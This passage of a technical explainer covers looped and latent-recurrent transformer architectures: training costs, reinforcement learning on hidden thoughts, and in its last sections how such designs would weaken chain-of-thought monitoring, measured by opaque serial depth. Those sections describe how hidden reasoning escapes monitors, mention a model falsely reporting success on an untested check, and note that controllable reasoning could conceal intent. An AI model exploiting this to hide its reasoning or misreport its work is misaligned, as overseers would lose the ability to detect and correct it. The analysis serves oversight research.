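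The two models took the same time to train, but Loopie performed more operations. Storing half as many layers halves the intermediate results that training has to keep in memory, so each chip can process twice as many texts at once and waste less of its capacity. Gao and colleagues used the time this saved to make the model wider. The ordinary model has 48 layers of width 2,048, and Loopie has 27 layers of width 2,304 that it runs twice, so the ratio of operations is roughly

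(27 × 2 × 2,304²) / (48 × 2,048²) ≈ 1.42

Developers pay for hours, so this is a real advantage, but its size depends on how short of memory the ordinary model was. A developer with more memory per chip, or a better way of dividing the model among chips, might see a smaller gain.

*Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) comes closer to comparing models that use the same number of operations. Its models use fewer experts at a time when they run more loops, which keeps the computation per token nearly constant. Models with four loops predicted text better than those with none, two or three. One likely reason is that a mixture of experts can send a token to different experts on each pass, so a second loop can use parameters that the first didn't, which is impossible in a dense model.

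For dense models, extra parameters are a better use of training compute than extra loops. For mixtures of experts, which most frontier developers probably use, two to four loops could well be slightly better than extra parameters. That would be reason enough for a company to build a looped model even if it did no reinforcement learning.

### What loops save in generation

Generation is slow largely because chips have to fetch weights from memory. Looped transformers use the same weights several times, but *LoopKV* (2026) points out that the chip usually has to fetch them again on every loop. It could avoid this if the looped weights fitted in its on-chip memory, but in the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on eight H800s, a single layer takes up about 220 MB per chip, which is too much. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), ordinary looping therefore multiplies the waiting time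 by the number of loops and also enlarges the cache.

The same example shows what looping could save. Suppose a developer replaces the model's 80 layers with 40 layers that run twice, and generates rollouts of 131,072 tokens with the ordinary cache. By Schwethelm and colleagues' scaling law, the looped model's 35 billion parameters are equivalent to about 48 billion (35 × 2^0.46) in an ordinary model, so the fair comparison is with an ordinary model of about 55 layers.

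| Model | Weights | Rollouts that fit | Tokens per second, all rollouts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 separate layers | 140 GB | 11 | 480 |
| 40 layers, run twice | 70 GB | 13 | 500 |
| The same, with both loops sharing one cache | 70 GB | 26 | 550 |
| The same, with both loops also running side by side | 70 GB | 26 | 1,100 |
| 55 separate layers, about as good as the looped model | 96 GB | 18 | 770 |

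Plain looping brings almost no gain over the 80-layer model and is well behind the ordinary model of equal quality. Sharing a cache doubles the number of rollouts that fit, but each loop still has to read the cache, so throughput barely rises. The looped model comes out ahead only when the loops run side by side, because both loops can then use the same cache read.

*InfuseLoop* (2026) improves on a design that does this. In the sentence "The ferry leaves at noon", the second loop for "noon" starts from the first loop's result for "at", which the model computed one step earlier. All the loops for the newest token can then run at the same time. This passes hidden information from token to token, but only across as many tokens as there are loops, so training can still go round by round. The original design had spikes in its training loss and scored below ordinary looping. *InfuseLoop* closed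 more than half of the gap in loss, and with eight loops its average test score was 0.59 points below that of ordinary looping. The last looped row in the table is still optimistic, because it assumes that neither change reduces quality.

Cache sharing may also fail on the long chains of reasoning that reinforcement learning produces. Zhu and colleagues reported that Ouro could keep only the last loop's cache with almost no loss in performance. When Marchenko and colleagues tried this on a larger training run, the model got worse at long chains of reasoning. Keeping the first loop's cache and one shared cache for the other three loops was safer and still halved the cache's memory use.

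Marchenko and colleagues made their looped model 1.65 times as fast at generating one text at a time by using an early loop as the drafter for speculative decoding. But their 3.9-billion-parameter model with a separate drafter was about as fast, generating 251 tokens per second compared with the looped model's 245. None of this matches the large savings that linear recurrence offers on long rollouts.

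### How many loops stay useful

A developer who wanted long hidden reasoning would need many more than two loops, but training tends to become unstable well before that many. Zhu and colleagues began with eight loops, saw sudden spikes in the loss, and cut the number to four. In an eight-loop run by Marchenko and colleagues, each of the last four loops lowered the loss by about 0.01 nats or less.

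Several groups have worked on this problem in 2026. Fu and colleagues found that ordinary looped models with 318 million parameters got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, while a stabilised version could train with twelve. Parcae and DeepLoop are also designed to be stable, though DeepLoop's experiments stop at seven loops. *Looping Beyond Twice* reports its best average score at twelve loops when computation was allowed to grow, but the gains were already levelling off.

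Huginn is stable at 32 loops, but most of the benefit comes early. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored 28.0 with four loops, 35.2 with eight, 37.7 with 16 and 38.2 with 32. Harder tasks, such as school maths, benefit from more loops. But a model that learns to settle into a steady state eventually stops changing that state, so the property that keeps the loops stable probably also limits how many of them are useful.

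The most extreme result comes from a puzzle solver. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, trained a model called InfiLoop with 7 million parameters to fill in hard Sudoku grids. They noticed that looped models often find a correct answer and then overwrite it. In a comparison model, 20.9% of the cells that were right halfway through a run became wrong at some later point. InfiLoop keeps a running state h and decides how far to move towards each new proposal z:

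hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γₜ(zₜ − hₜ₋₁)

The step size γ lies between 0 and 1. It averages about 0.40 while the model is searching, jumps to 0.91 when the model completes the puzzle, and then falls back. Only 2.4% of InfiLoop's correct cells later became incorrect.

InfiLoop kept improving past 20,000 steps, but a "step" is one executed layer, so the number of loops is much smaller. It solved 90.9% of Sudoku puzzles after 1,872 layers, 92.4% after 3,744 and 92.7% after 24,960. The final gain of 0.3 percentage points took almost seven times the computation. Sudoku also suits looping unusually well, because the whole problem is visible from the start and the model can check every cell against fixed rules.

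The forecast about looped transformers requires 10,000 heavy operations before a token, or 2,500 layers at Roger's four operations per layer. InfiLoop shows that a network can still work at that depth, but Huginn reaches only 260 layers, or about 1,000 operations, at 64 loops, the most its developers tried. None of the language models discussed here comes within a factor of nine of the threshold, and the trend in larger models has been towards fewer loops, from Huginn's 32 to Ouro's four and Loopie's two.

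### Reinforcement learning on looped models

If developers chose looping for the sake of reinforcement learning, looped models should at least improve when trained with it. In the first attempts, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the looped model Ouro on worked examples and then tried two standard reinforcement learning methods, but neither brought a significant gain.

Ouro's ability to stop looping early on easy tokens caused part of the trouble. Fast generation software requires every token to take the same path through the network, so the team generated rollouts with all four loops and afterwards picked the loop at which the model would have stopped. Training therefore updated one version of the model on text that another version had written. Fixing the number of loops at four removed this mismatch and training ran normally, but scores still didn't improve. Zhu and colleagues suspect that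 such small models had little left to gain after so much fine-tuning.

Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, blame GRPO for crediting only the last loop. Their method, RLTT, replaces log P(token) in the training objective with

ω₁ log P₁(token) + … + ω_T log P_T(token)

where Pₜ is the prediction after loop t and the weights ω add up to one. On the larger Ouro model, it raised the MATH-500 score from 75.6 to 86.0, while GRPO raised it to 79.0. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, the score rose from 13.3 to 33.3, or from four problems to ten.

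This explanation seems too strong. Only the last layer of an ordinary transformer makes the prediction, yet gradients still reach the layers below. GRPO also improved Ouro in Williams and Tureci's own tests, though by less than RLTT did. They allowed at most 3,072 tokens per answer, far too few for this model, which scored 64.7 on the same AIME in Zhu and colleagues' tests. RLTT made answers shorter, so much of its advantage could come from finishing before the limit. Shorter answers would still be useful for rollouts. Training with RLTT took 10% less time than with GRPO, even though RLTT needs more memory to keep every loop's predictions.

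Other results fit the idea that a model's room for improvement matters more than the method. RLTT added twelve points on GSM8K when Marchenko and colleagues applied it to a model that succeeded in about 30% of its rollouts, but it left the MATH score unchanged for a model that already succeeded in about three quarters. In another run, reinforcement learning made the model stop looping too early. *LoopRPT* (2026) reports that GRPO failed to converge when training a looped model, and likewise attributes this to the lack of credit for earlier loops.

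Loopie is the strongest evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning methods can work on looped models. Gao and colleagues trained it on mathematics and then code, with rollouts of up to 64,000 tokens and a reward that depended only on the final result. The model always ran two loops, which avoids the problems with early stopping. The finished model scored 92.1 on the 2024 AIME. Its reasoning scores had already risen steadily during earlier training on 2 trillion tokens of worked examples, which may account for much of its ability. Still, such a run would hardly have been possible if looped models couldn't learn from rewards.

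### What OpenAI has said about Astra

*The Information* published its report in early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. According to the report, OpenAI had limited its use of recurrent depth to keep the chain of thought readable. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki and several colleagues criticised the report for causing undue alarm and said that OpenAI had restricted how far it used looping. That comes close to confirming that Astra loops. Kahn also reports that Pachocki promised to share more about the architecture later in the same reply on X that put the depth of current models within a factor of two of GPT-4's. On 9 September, after the model's release, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) still described the details of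 its architecture as rumours.

Pachocki's statement limits Astra's depth, but we can infer much less from it about the number of loops. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's number of layers, but if it had about 100, like GPT-3, Astra could run up to 200 layers per token. It could loop 100 layers twice or 50 layers four times. It could also loop a small block 32 times, as Huginn does, because that reaches only 132 layers. Outside guesses of three or four loops are therefore plausible, but there is little evidence for them. Outsiders can also only infer whether the number of loops varies from token to token, whether the loops share a cache, and whether OpenAI trained the model with more loops than users get. On any reading of the statement, Astra performs less than a tenth of the 10,000 operations that would count as a shift.

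### Reinforcement learning or the cost of serving users

Kahn says the benefit is that the model needs less computing power for each prompt, at a time when businesses complain about the price of frontier models. That suggests the aim is to reduce the cost of serving users. The claim is slightly odd, though, because an ordinary looped model needs more computation per token than a non-looped model of the same quality. In Schwethelm and colleagues' example, the looped model uses as much computation as a non-looped model with a billion parameters but only matches the quality of one with 580 million.

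Looping could still make each prompt cheaper if the model spends fewer loops on easy tokens, writes shorter chains of thought, or needs fewer chips to hold its weights. Each of these would also make rollouts cheaper, so we can't infer from cheaper prompts which purpose OpenAI had in mind. Loopie's advantage comes from using chips better during pretraining, which suggests another motive. That is nearly the reverse of the forecast, in which developers accept slower pretraining for the sake of reinforcement learning.

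Adding the loops to a pretrained model just before reinforcement learning would be a clearer sign, and it is possible. Marchenko and colleagues converted a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a looped one with under 1% of its original training compute. With two loops, it scored 71.0 on GSM8K, compared with 66.6 for the same model after equal further training without loops. But an ordinary 4-billion-parameter model with the same further training scored 82.9 using similar compute per token, so a developer that already had a larger model would have little reason to add loops to a smaller one. Nothing in Pachocki's reply or Kahn's account indicates that OpenAI built Astra this way, and cheaper training and serving are enough to explain the choice.

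## Judge whether hidden thoughts passed between tokens can be trained

A looped transformer has to finish its hidden reasoning within a limited number of loops per token. With token-to-token latent recurrence, that reasoning can continue from one token to the next for as long as the model runs. The forecast predicts this design most directly, but developers will adopt it only if they can train it, first on text and then with rewards.

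### Coconut's training in stages

Coconut, from late 2024, feeds a trained transformer's last-layer vector back into the model in place of a token's embedding (the vector that represents a token as it enters the model).

No dataset contains examples of good hidden thoughts, so *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* starts from written solutions and gradually replaces their steps with hidden thoughts. In one problem, John's grass grows half an inch a month, he pays $100 each time it is cut from four inches to two, and the model has to work out what he pays per year. The written solution has four steps: 4 − 2 = 2 inches, 2 / 0.5 = 4 months, 12 / 4 = 3 cuts, 3 × $100 = $300. The model first learns to write all four. In the next stage, two hidden thoughts replace the first step and the model writes the rest. Later stages replace more steps, until the model goes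 from six hidden thoughts straight to the answer. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the hidden thoughts are trained to help predict that text, whether or not they encode the steps they replaced.

Each thought depends on the one before, so training with n thoughts takes n + 1 sequential passes through the model. That is manageable for six thoughts but not for thousands.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. ProsQA is a logic test in which the model has to find a path through a web of invented categories.

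| Training method | GSM8K, school maths | ProsQA, logic |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answers only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Same stages, with meaningless pause tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1 | 96.6 |
| Same stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6 | 95.5 |
| Hidden thoughts without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |

On ProsQA, Coconut easily beat written reasoning, but the model did nearly as well when the same staged training left out the hidden thoughts. On GSM8K, the hidden thoughts clearly helped, and Coconut used a third as many steps as written reasoning but was less accurate.

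The gains were smaller in larger models. Coconut scored 17.6 points higher than answering directly with GPT-2, 5.7 points higher with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.4 points higher with an 8-billion-parameter one. The Llama runs used half as many thoughts per step and fewer rounds of training, so size may not be the only reason.

The last row of the table is discouraging for reinforcement learning. Without the stages, the model did not learn useful thoughts from questions and answers, even though exact gradients reached every thought. Reinforcement learning with a single reward at the end of a rollout provides less information than those gradients.

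Hidden thoughts can keep several options open, though. In one ProsQA puzzle, the model gave its most likely next step a probability of 0.33 after one thought. After the second thought, it gave 0.87 to a step from a different branch. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how choosing a token commits the model to one path, which allows precise calculation but lets an early mistake spoil the rest of the reasoning.

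### Hidden feedback alongside ordinary text

The main designs from 2026 add a hidden channel alongside the text, but the model still writes every token. This makes pretraining easier because the model has a known next token to predict at every position.

Huang and colleagues pretrained models of 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters this way, using parallel passes that only approximate the true hidden states. To test the approximation, they also trained much smaller models exactly, token by token, on texts of 256 tokens. The parallel method achieved about three quarters of the improvement from exact training, with three sequential stages instead of 256.

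Another experiment tested a four-layer model on a harder version of the cup game, in which five objects are repeatedly reshuffled. Both an ordinary transformer and the recurrent model trained on sequences of 64 reshuffles. The transformer stayed at least 90% accurate for 5 reshuffles and the recurrent model for 24, so the hidden channel does help the model track the objects for longer. But an ideal recurrent network could track them indefinitely, and this one's accuracy fell below 90% well before the length it had trained on.

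Oncescu and colleagues train their Recurrent Transformer without approximation, one position after another. With 300 million parameters and six layers, it reached a loss of 2.860. The best of three ordinary transformers of the same size had 24 layers and reached 2.892. Recurrence along the text can therefore replace some of a network's depth. Halving the number of layers and widening the remaining ones to compensate also shrinks the KV cache by about 30%. But they trained on only about 3 billion tokens, and most of the model's scores on question-answering tests were close to chance, so we can learn little about reasoning from the experiment.

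Zhang's Recurrent Looped Transformer goes furthest towards unlimited hidden reasoning. Its 48 serial decoder layers pass their final hidden state and a cache of recent keys and values from each token to the next, so after 131,072 tokens the hidden path is about 6.3 million layers long. Zhang accepts the serial computation that the other designs try to avoid. He has published no scores, and lists better reasoning among the benefits not yet established.

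The largest pretraining run by number of tokens comes from Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*. Their models have a billion parameters and trained on up to 400 billion tokens. When the model has written a token, it combines the token's embedding e with the top-layer vector h that produced it:

next input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The token therefore acts as a gate, controlling which parts of the hidden vector get through. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

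In training, the model first reads the whole text normally. In the second pass, "noon" in the ferry sentence also receives the top-layer vector that the first pass computed for "at". In the third pass, "noon" receives the second pass's vector for "at", which includes feedback from "leaves". Each pass processes all the tokens in parallel and extends the hidden chain by one token.

Wang and colleagues save compute by adding these passes late in training. Three quarters of training uses one pass, as for an ordinary transformer, 22% uses two and 3% uses three, so the total computation is 1.28 times what it would be with one pass throughout. Including the three-pass training kept the hidden states stable even after 1,000 passes. Without it, they became unstable when the feedback ran for longer than in training.

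The table gives scores after instruction tuning. The maths tests allow one attempt, and the coding tests count a success in any of three.

| Test | Transformer, 400 billion tokens | Transformer, 1 trillion tokens | Hidden feedback, 400 billion tokens | The same, reading the prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 71.8 |
| MATH-500 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 45.4 | 48.4 |
| HumanEval, code | 44.9 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 47.6 |
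| MBPP, code | 40.3 | 41.9 | 40.6 | 41.7 |

Hidden feedback probably improves scores, but only slightly. The hidden-feedback model used as much compute as a transformer trained on 512 billion tokens. We can estimate that transformer's scores by assuming they rise steadily with the logarithm of training tokens. Compared with that estimate, the hidden-feedback model scores about 2 points higher on GSM8K and 1 higher on HumanEval, 1 lower on MATH-500 and the same on MBPP. When it reads the prompt twice, it scores 1 to 3 points higher on every test. Even this comparison slightly favours hidden feedback, because instruction tuning used three passes for the hidden-feedback model and one for the transformer.

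### Why parallel training works

The three-pass method makes hidden feedback much cheaper to train than the earlier cost model assumed. Suppose pretraining costs 1.28 times as much as for a transformer, generation costs the same, and learning from rollouts takes three passes instead of one. With reinforcement learning at half of training hours, the total is

0.5 × 1.28 + 0.5 × (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3) = 1.39

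times a transformer's, compared with 2.26 for Huang and colleagues' design. Rollouts half as long would cancel nearly all the extra cost. The estimate counts passes, and real hardware would probably be slower, as it was for Huang and colleagues.

Hidden feedback may shorten rollouts. Wang and colleagues' model often wrote less reasoning with it before instruction tuning. The effect weakened afterward, possibly because the model was imitating solutions from ordinary text-based reasoners. Reinforcement learning on the model's own rollouts might preserve the shorter style, but they haven't tried it. That experiment would be more directly relevant to the forecast than any result so far.

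As with Huang, Ma and Liu's models, the success of so few passes suggests that these models do little hidden reasoning that spans many tokens. Three passes give a position exact feedback from only the two tokens before it. Yet in Wang and colleagues' test on four written solutions averaging 420 tokens, three passes rebuilt the KV cache with an error of about 1% and left the model's preferred next token unchanged at 99.88% of positions.

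Three passes through 24 layers make 72 layers, or about 290 heavy operations by Roger's count. But on paper, the hidden path continues through every token the model writes, so it reaches 10,000 operations after 105 tokens. A frontier model of this kind would therefore count as a shift to token-to-token latent recurrence even if it did most of its long reasoning in text. Three passes would probably not be enough to train a model to reason in long hidden chains. Mozer and colleagues' argument that unlimited state tracking rules out parallel training also supports this view.

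### What reinforcement learning needs from a hidden thought

When a model chooses its written tokens at random, its attempts differ, so one can turn out better than the others. Each choice also has a probability that the trainer can adjust.

A hidden thought normally lacks both the randomness and the probability that reinforcement learning needs. *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) points out that if a fixed rule determines a continuous thought, the same context always produces the same thought, so the model can't explore alternatives. *SLPO* (2026) notes that such thoughts also have no probability for the training formula to use. Even when a thought has a probability, the trainer still has to work out whether a success came from a good thought, a lucky answer or an earlier step.

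Designs that write text beside the hidden channel avoid most of this problem because the model still samples its words. Huang and colleagues could therefore use GRPO almost unchanged in their school-maths experiment. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) applies the same idea to models that switch between text and hidden thoughts. Its version of GRPO calculates probabilities only for the written tokens but keeps the hidden thoughts in the rollouts.

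*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) extends this approach to agents that use tools. The system records every hidden thought during a rollout and feeds them back in during the learning step, so the trainer evaluates each word in the context in which the model wrote it. But the trainer treats the recorded thoughts as constants, as Wang and colleagues point out, so training improves them only indirectly.

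*Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds the hidden channel during reinforcement learning. A learned gate gradually mixes hidden features into the embeddings of the written tokens, so the model needs no worked examples of hidden reasoning. The text stays readable, though it sometimes switches between languages. Wang and colleagues doubt that this opens a full route from deep layers to shallow ones, because the hidden features are a weighted mixture of token embeddings rather than the top-layer vector.

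### Noise as a substitute for sampling

The other approach makes the thoughts themselves random. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, replace each token of the reasoning with a "soft" token, the average of all token embeddings weighted by the model's probabilities. They then add random noise. If h is the vector the model computed, h̃ is the vector after the noise, and σ is the size of the noise, then

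log probability = −‖h̃ − h‖² / 2σ² + constant

The gradient of this with respect to h is (h̃ − h)/σ². Training therefore moves the model's thought h towards the noisy version h̃ after a success and away from it after a failure.

Noise also removes the need for serial replay. Once the system has stored the noisy thoughts, they are fixed inputs, just like written tokens, and a transformer can learn from all of them in parallel. Butt and colleagues trained on reasoning of up to 512 tokens, compared with Coconut's six thoughts, and report that their method needed minimal extra compute. A developer could pretrain an ordinary transformer, add noisy thoughts during reinforcement learning, and avoid most of the drawbacks of recurrence. However, the model has to find good thoughts by trial and error instead of following exact gradients through the chain.

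The noise doesn't close the wide channel either. Butt and colleagues set it at about a third of the typical size of the embeddings. For a hidden vector of 5,000 numbers with that much noise, the standard formula for a noisy channel gives a capacity of about

5,000 × ½ log₂(1 + 1/0.33²) ≈ 8,400 bits

That is a tenth of the 80,000 bits without noise but still about 500 times as much as a token. Soft tokens use less of this capacity than a free hidden vector could, because they are always mixtures of existing embeddings. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which adds noise to the model's scores for each token before mixing the embeddings, warns that reasoning can degrade or start to repeat itself if the mixtures are unfamiliar to the model.

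Several newer methods assign credit to the hidden thoughts themselves. *Latent Thought Credit* (2026) samples more than one answer from the same hidden thought. If one thought leads to three correct answers out of four and another leads to one out of four, the first scores 0.75 and the second 0.25. The trainer can then encourage the first thought while discouraging the one wrong answer that followed it. *Latent Path Exploration via Potential-Guided Subtrajectory Balance* (2026) trains the model to move randomly between hidden states and gives credit to each state along the way, but it relies on supervision from a teacher.

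### What training with soft tokens achieved

Butt and colleagues compared three kinds of reinforcement learning with the same algorithm and number of steps. One used ordinary text, one used soft tokens, and one used "fuzzy" tokens, which are almost exactly ordinary tokens plus noise. All the models in the table reasoned in ordinary text when tested. Each cell gives the share of MATH-500 problems solved in one attempt, with the model always choosing its most likely token, followed by the share solved at least once in 32 random attempts.

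| Model and training problems | Before training | Text | Fuzzy tokens | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters, MATH | 38.0 / 82.0 | 49.1 / 78.7 | 48.5 / 81.5 | 44.5 / 82.2 |
| Qwen, 3 billion, MATH | 29.0 / 81.0 | 59.0 / 83.6 | 58.1 / 84.4 | 54.7 / 84.4 |
| Llama, 8 billion, GSM8K | 44.4 / 79.8 | 20.2 / 45.4 | 44.6 / 83.1 | 44.7 / 83.9 |

Reinforcement learning can therefore train continuous thoughts without breaking the model. But in the first two rows, text training gave the best score in one attempt, more than four points above soft tokens. Soft tokens do better when the model gets 32 attempts because they keep its answers varied. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama, soft-token training only preserved the variety the model already had.

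The 8-billion-parameter result looks dramatic because text training damaged the model. Soft tokens gained 0.3 points over the untrained model in one attempt. Fuzzy tokens did about as well as soft tokens at this size and better in the other two rows, so much of the benefit probably comes from the noise and little from the wider channel.

The models also did best when they switched back to ordinary text after training. So far, soft tokens give developers a way to train a model that reasons in text, but no reason to deploy one that reasons in hidden states.

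### How to read the next result

More papers of this kind will appear, and a few questions help to judge whether one of them supports the forecast.

- Is the text baseline equally well tuned? A hidden-reasoning model should compete with a text model that had the same data, the same effort on its settings and a fair limit on length. Butt and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter comparison would be misleading without the untrained model's score. Coconut's larger Llama models were compared only with models that answered directly.
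- Did both models use the same compute? In a reply to Arike (2025), in *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning*, the commenter nostalgebraist points out that a developer who can afford hidden recurrence could train a bigger transformer instead. Measured hours are the best basis, since Huang and colleagues' larger model beats a transformer on theoretical cost but only matches it on measured training time.
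- Does the gain survive above a few billion parameters? A larger transformer usually has more layers and can do more between tokens, so it may need the extra channel less. Wang and colleagues expect the opposite, because the top layer of a larger model contains richer information.
- Does it hold on long tasks? An agent may have to remember hundreds of intermediate results and recover from its mistakes, which a problem with a one-paragraph solution doesn't test. It also matters whether the model writes less as a result. As nostalgebraist notes, a developer might use hidden reasoning and a full chain of thought together if the combination solves harder problems.

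The largest published experiments are still far from the frontier:

| Design | Largest model | Training | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 8 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | Six hidden thoughts |
| Soft tokens | 8 billion | Reinforcement learning | 512 tokens |
| Latent Recurrent Transformer | 2.1 billion | Pretraining on about 170 billion tokens | School maths |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | 1 billion | Pretraining on 400 billion tokens | Short maths and coding problems |
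| Recurrent Transformer | 300 million | Pretraining on about 3 billion tokens | Not tested on long reasoning |

The table leaves out Danieli and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter networks because their simplified hidden state can do little reasoning. Among designs that send information from deep layers back to shallow ones, the two largest pretraining runs each took about 4 × 10²¹ operations, roughly 1/25,000 of a 10²⁶-operation run. None of the reinforcement learning scores come from rollouts of tens of thousands of tokens, the length at which hidden reasoning would have to outperform reasoning in text to justify a switch.

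## Work out what each architecture does to monitoring

Long hidden reasoning would also make a model harder to monitor, a drawback that training hours don't measure. Developers now look for misbehaviour partly by having another model read the chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, this can be far more effective than checking a model's actions and outputs alone. How much of that advantage would remain depends on the kind of recurrence and on changes in training unrelated to architecture.

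### Why hard problems leave a written trace

Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, and a model can do one step per layer. With 64 layers, it does 64 steps and then has to write down its result. The task takes 16 passes, so a reader sees 15 intermediate results before the answer. If the model runs all 64 layers four times per token, it does 256 steps per token and writes three intermediate results. If it feeds its top-layer vector into the bottom layer at the next token, it can do all 1,000 steps without writing any of them down.

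*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses this limit to argue for reading the text. The most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, require elaborate planning, and a transformer has to do long planning in its chain of thought. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, add support from complexity theory. If some widely believed conjectures hold, low-depth circuits can't solve a standard kind of planning problem, so a network of limited depth should struggle to do much planning in a single pass.

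The argument doesn't cover short thoughts. A model may need only one pass to decide to report success on a test it never ran. The limit also doesn't guarantee that the written steps mean what they appear to mean.

### How to measure the longest hidden chain

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this limit into the number that Redwood Research later adapted, called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest computation a model can perform without passing through something people can interpret, such as a written token. They measure this length in rounds of elementary operations, each on one or two numbers. Adding four numbers takes two rounds, because a circuit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums. Adding 8,192 numbers takes 13 rounds.

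This is where the logarithms in Redwood Research's formula for a standard transformer come from. With vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, each layer contributes 4 × 13 operations for the width, 17 for the length and a fixed 17, or 86 in all. A model with 64 layers then has a depth of

64 × 86 = 5,504

Doubling the length of the text adds only 64 to this depth, and doubling the width adds 256. A developer can therefore make a transformer much larger without making it much deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that depth rose only from 4,490 to 11,662 between the Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. Redwood Research also finds that depth has grown slowly in open-weight models, though the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because they define elementary operations differently.

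The next table applies three kinds of recurrence to the same 64-layer model.

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 5,504 |
| Whole stack run four times per token | About 22,000 |
| Nonlinear state that stays within each layer, over 10,000 tokens | About 870,000 |
| Hidden thoughts from top layer to bottom layer, over 10,000 tokens | About 55 million |

The third design is the classic recurrent network. A hidden path through it can go up to the next layer or across to the next token, but not back down, so the path's length is roughly the number of layers plus the number of tokens. If the top layer feeds the bottom one, the length is roughly the number of layers times the number of tokens. The figure of 870,000 assumes that each step takes 86 operations, the same as a transformer layer.

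Four loops would give this model a depth of 22,000, compared with about 17,000 for the deepest open model that reasons in text. Redwood Research would be surprised only if a closed model had more than twice the open model's depth, or about 34,000, so a monitor would lose about as much from a few loops as from a very deep ordinary transformer. It would lose much more from long chains of hidden thoughts, which would bring the depth to 55 million, more than 1,600 times the top of that range.

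Linear recurrence is much closer in depth to an ordinary transformer. Still, Redwood finds that Kimi K3 has significantly more depth per layer than standard transformers, and calls the changes that cause this "somewhat concerning" for monitoring. K3 has 93 layers that pass information between tokens. If its total depth is below 17,000, those layers average at most 183 operations each, about twice as many as in the example.

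The compute each design needs for long rollouts also affects how much text a monitor can read. Linear recurrence reduces that compute, so developers have less reason to cut the reasoning short. Token-to-token designs that keep a KV cache can reduce it only by shortening the rollouts, which leaves the monitor less text.

### What the measure misses

Depth measures how much hidden serial reasoning a design allows, and a model with that design may do far less. For example, Wang and colleagues' hidden-feedback model would count as very deep over a long answer, but it probably does little hidden reasoning that spans many tokens.

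Redwood Research admits that the measure can also be wrong about ordinary designs. The measure gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro a high depth because of sequential operations that involve very little computation, which Redwood considers a flaw in the definition. The measure would also miss an important change, in which several deeply recurrent models stop writing to each other in words and exchange hidden states instead.

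The depth stays the same even if training makes the chain of thought unreadable. Redwood designed it this way so that a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the architecture, the training recipe and how the company plans to run the model. Written tokens count as interpretable if the model first learned them from human-readable material and the developer has not repurposed them as a code for hidden states, even if reinforcement learning later turns them into gibberish. Other measurements therefore have to show how much a model can do in its hidden steps and how informative its text is.

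### What models can do without writing

A model's no-CoT capability, which is what it can do without writing any reasoning, can grow even if its architecture stays the same. For example, the written solution to the lawn-mowing problem used to train Coconut had four steps. A better-trained transformer with the same number of layers might answer $300 without writing any of them.

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study of what drives this growth. It examined two proxies for monitorability, no-CoT capability and CoT controllability. CoT controllability is how well a model can deliberately shape its own reasoning text. High controllability is a warning sign, because a model that can change its reasoning on request might also be able to change it to conceal something.

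| What the study varied | What it found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Lower perplexity improves reasoning without text |
| Architecture | Some changes improve reasoning without text |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase controllability |
| Training on text that models generated | Can increase controllability |

Pachocki and colleagues call both proxies imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up. The division in the table matters for the forecast about recurrence because moving compute into reinforcement learning may make the chain of thought less trustworthy under any architecture, while changing the architecture affects how much the model can do without it.

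*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) collects evidence on the first row. It finds that improving a base model's perplexity reliably increases what later versions can do without verbalising their reasoning. A plausible explanation is that people often leave out steps when they write, so a model has to work out the missing steps internally to predict the next word well. The post also argues that architectural improvements such as looping can increase this capability further.

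The correlation doesn't show that perplexity is the cause, because models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and trained on more data, and they often have more layers. But better pretraining probably has some effect. If so, the limit on pretraining loss that Pachocki has proposed would slow the growth in no-CoT capability that comes from pretraining, but developers could still increase that capability by changing the architecture.

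Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026) reports some of the post's figures, but it is a satirical digest written by an AI, so they need checking before anyone relies on them. According to the digest, an internal OpenAI model can do tasks that take a person 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) without writing out its reasoning. If the trend held, models would manage hour-long tasks this way in 2027.

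### The dispute over Astra

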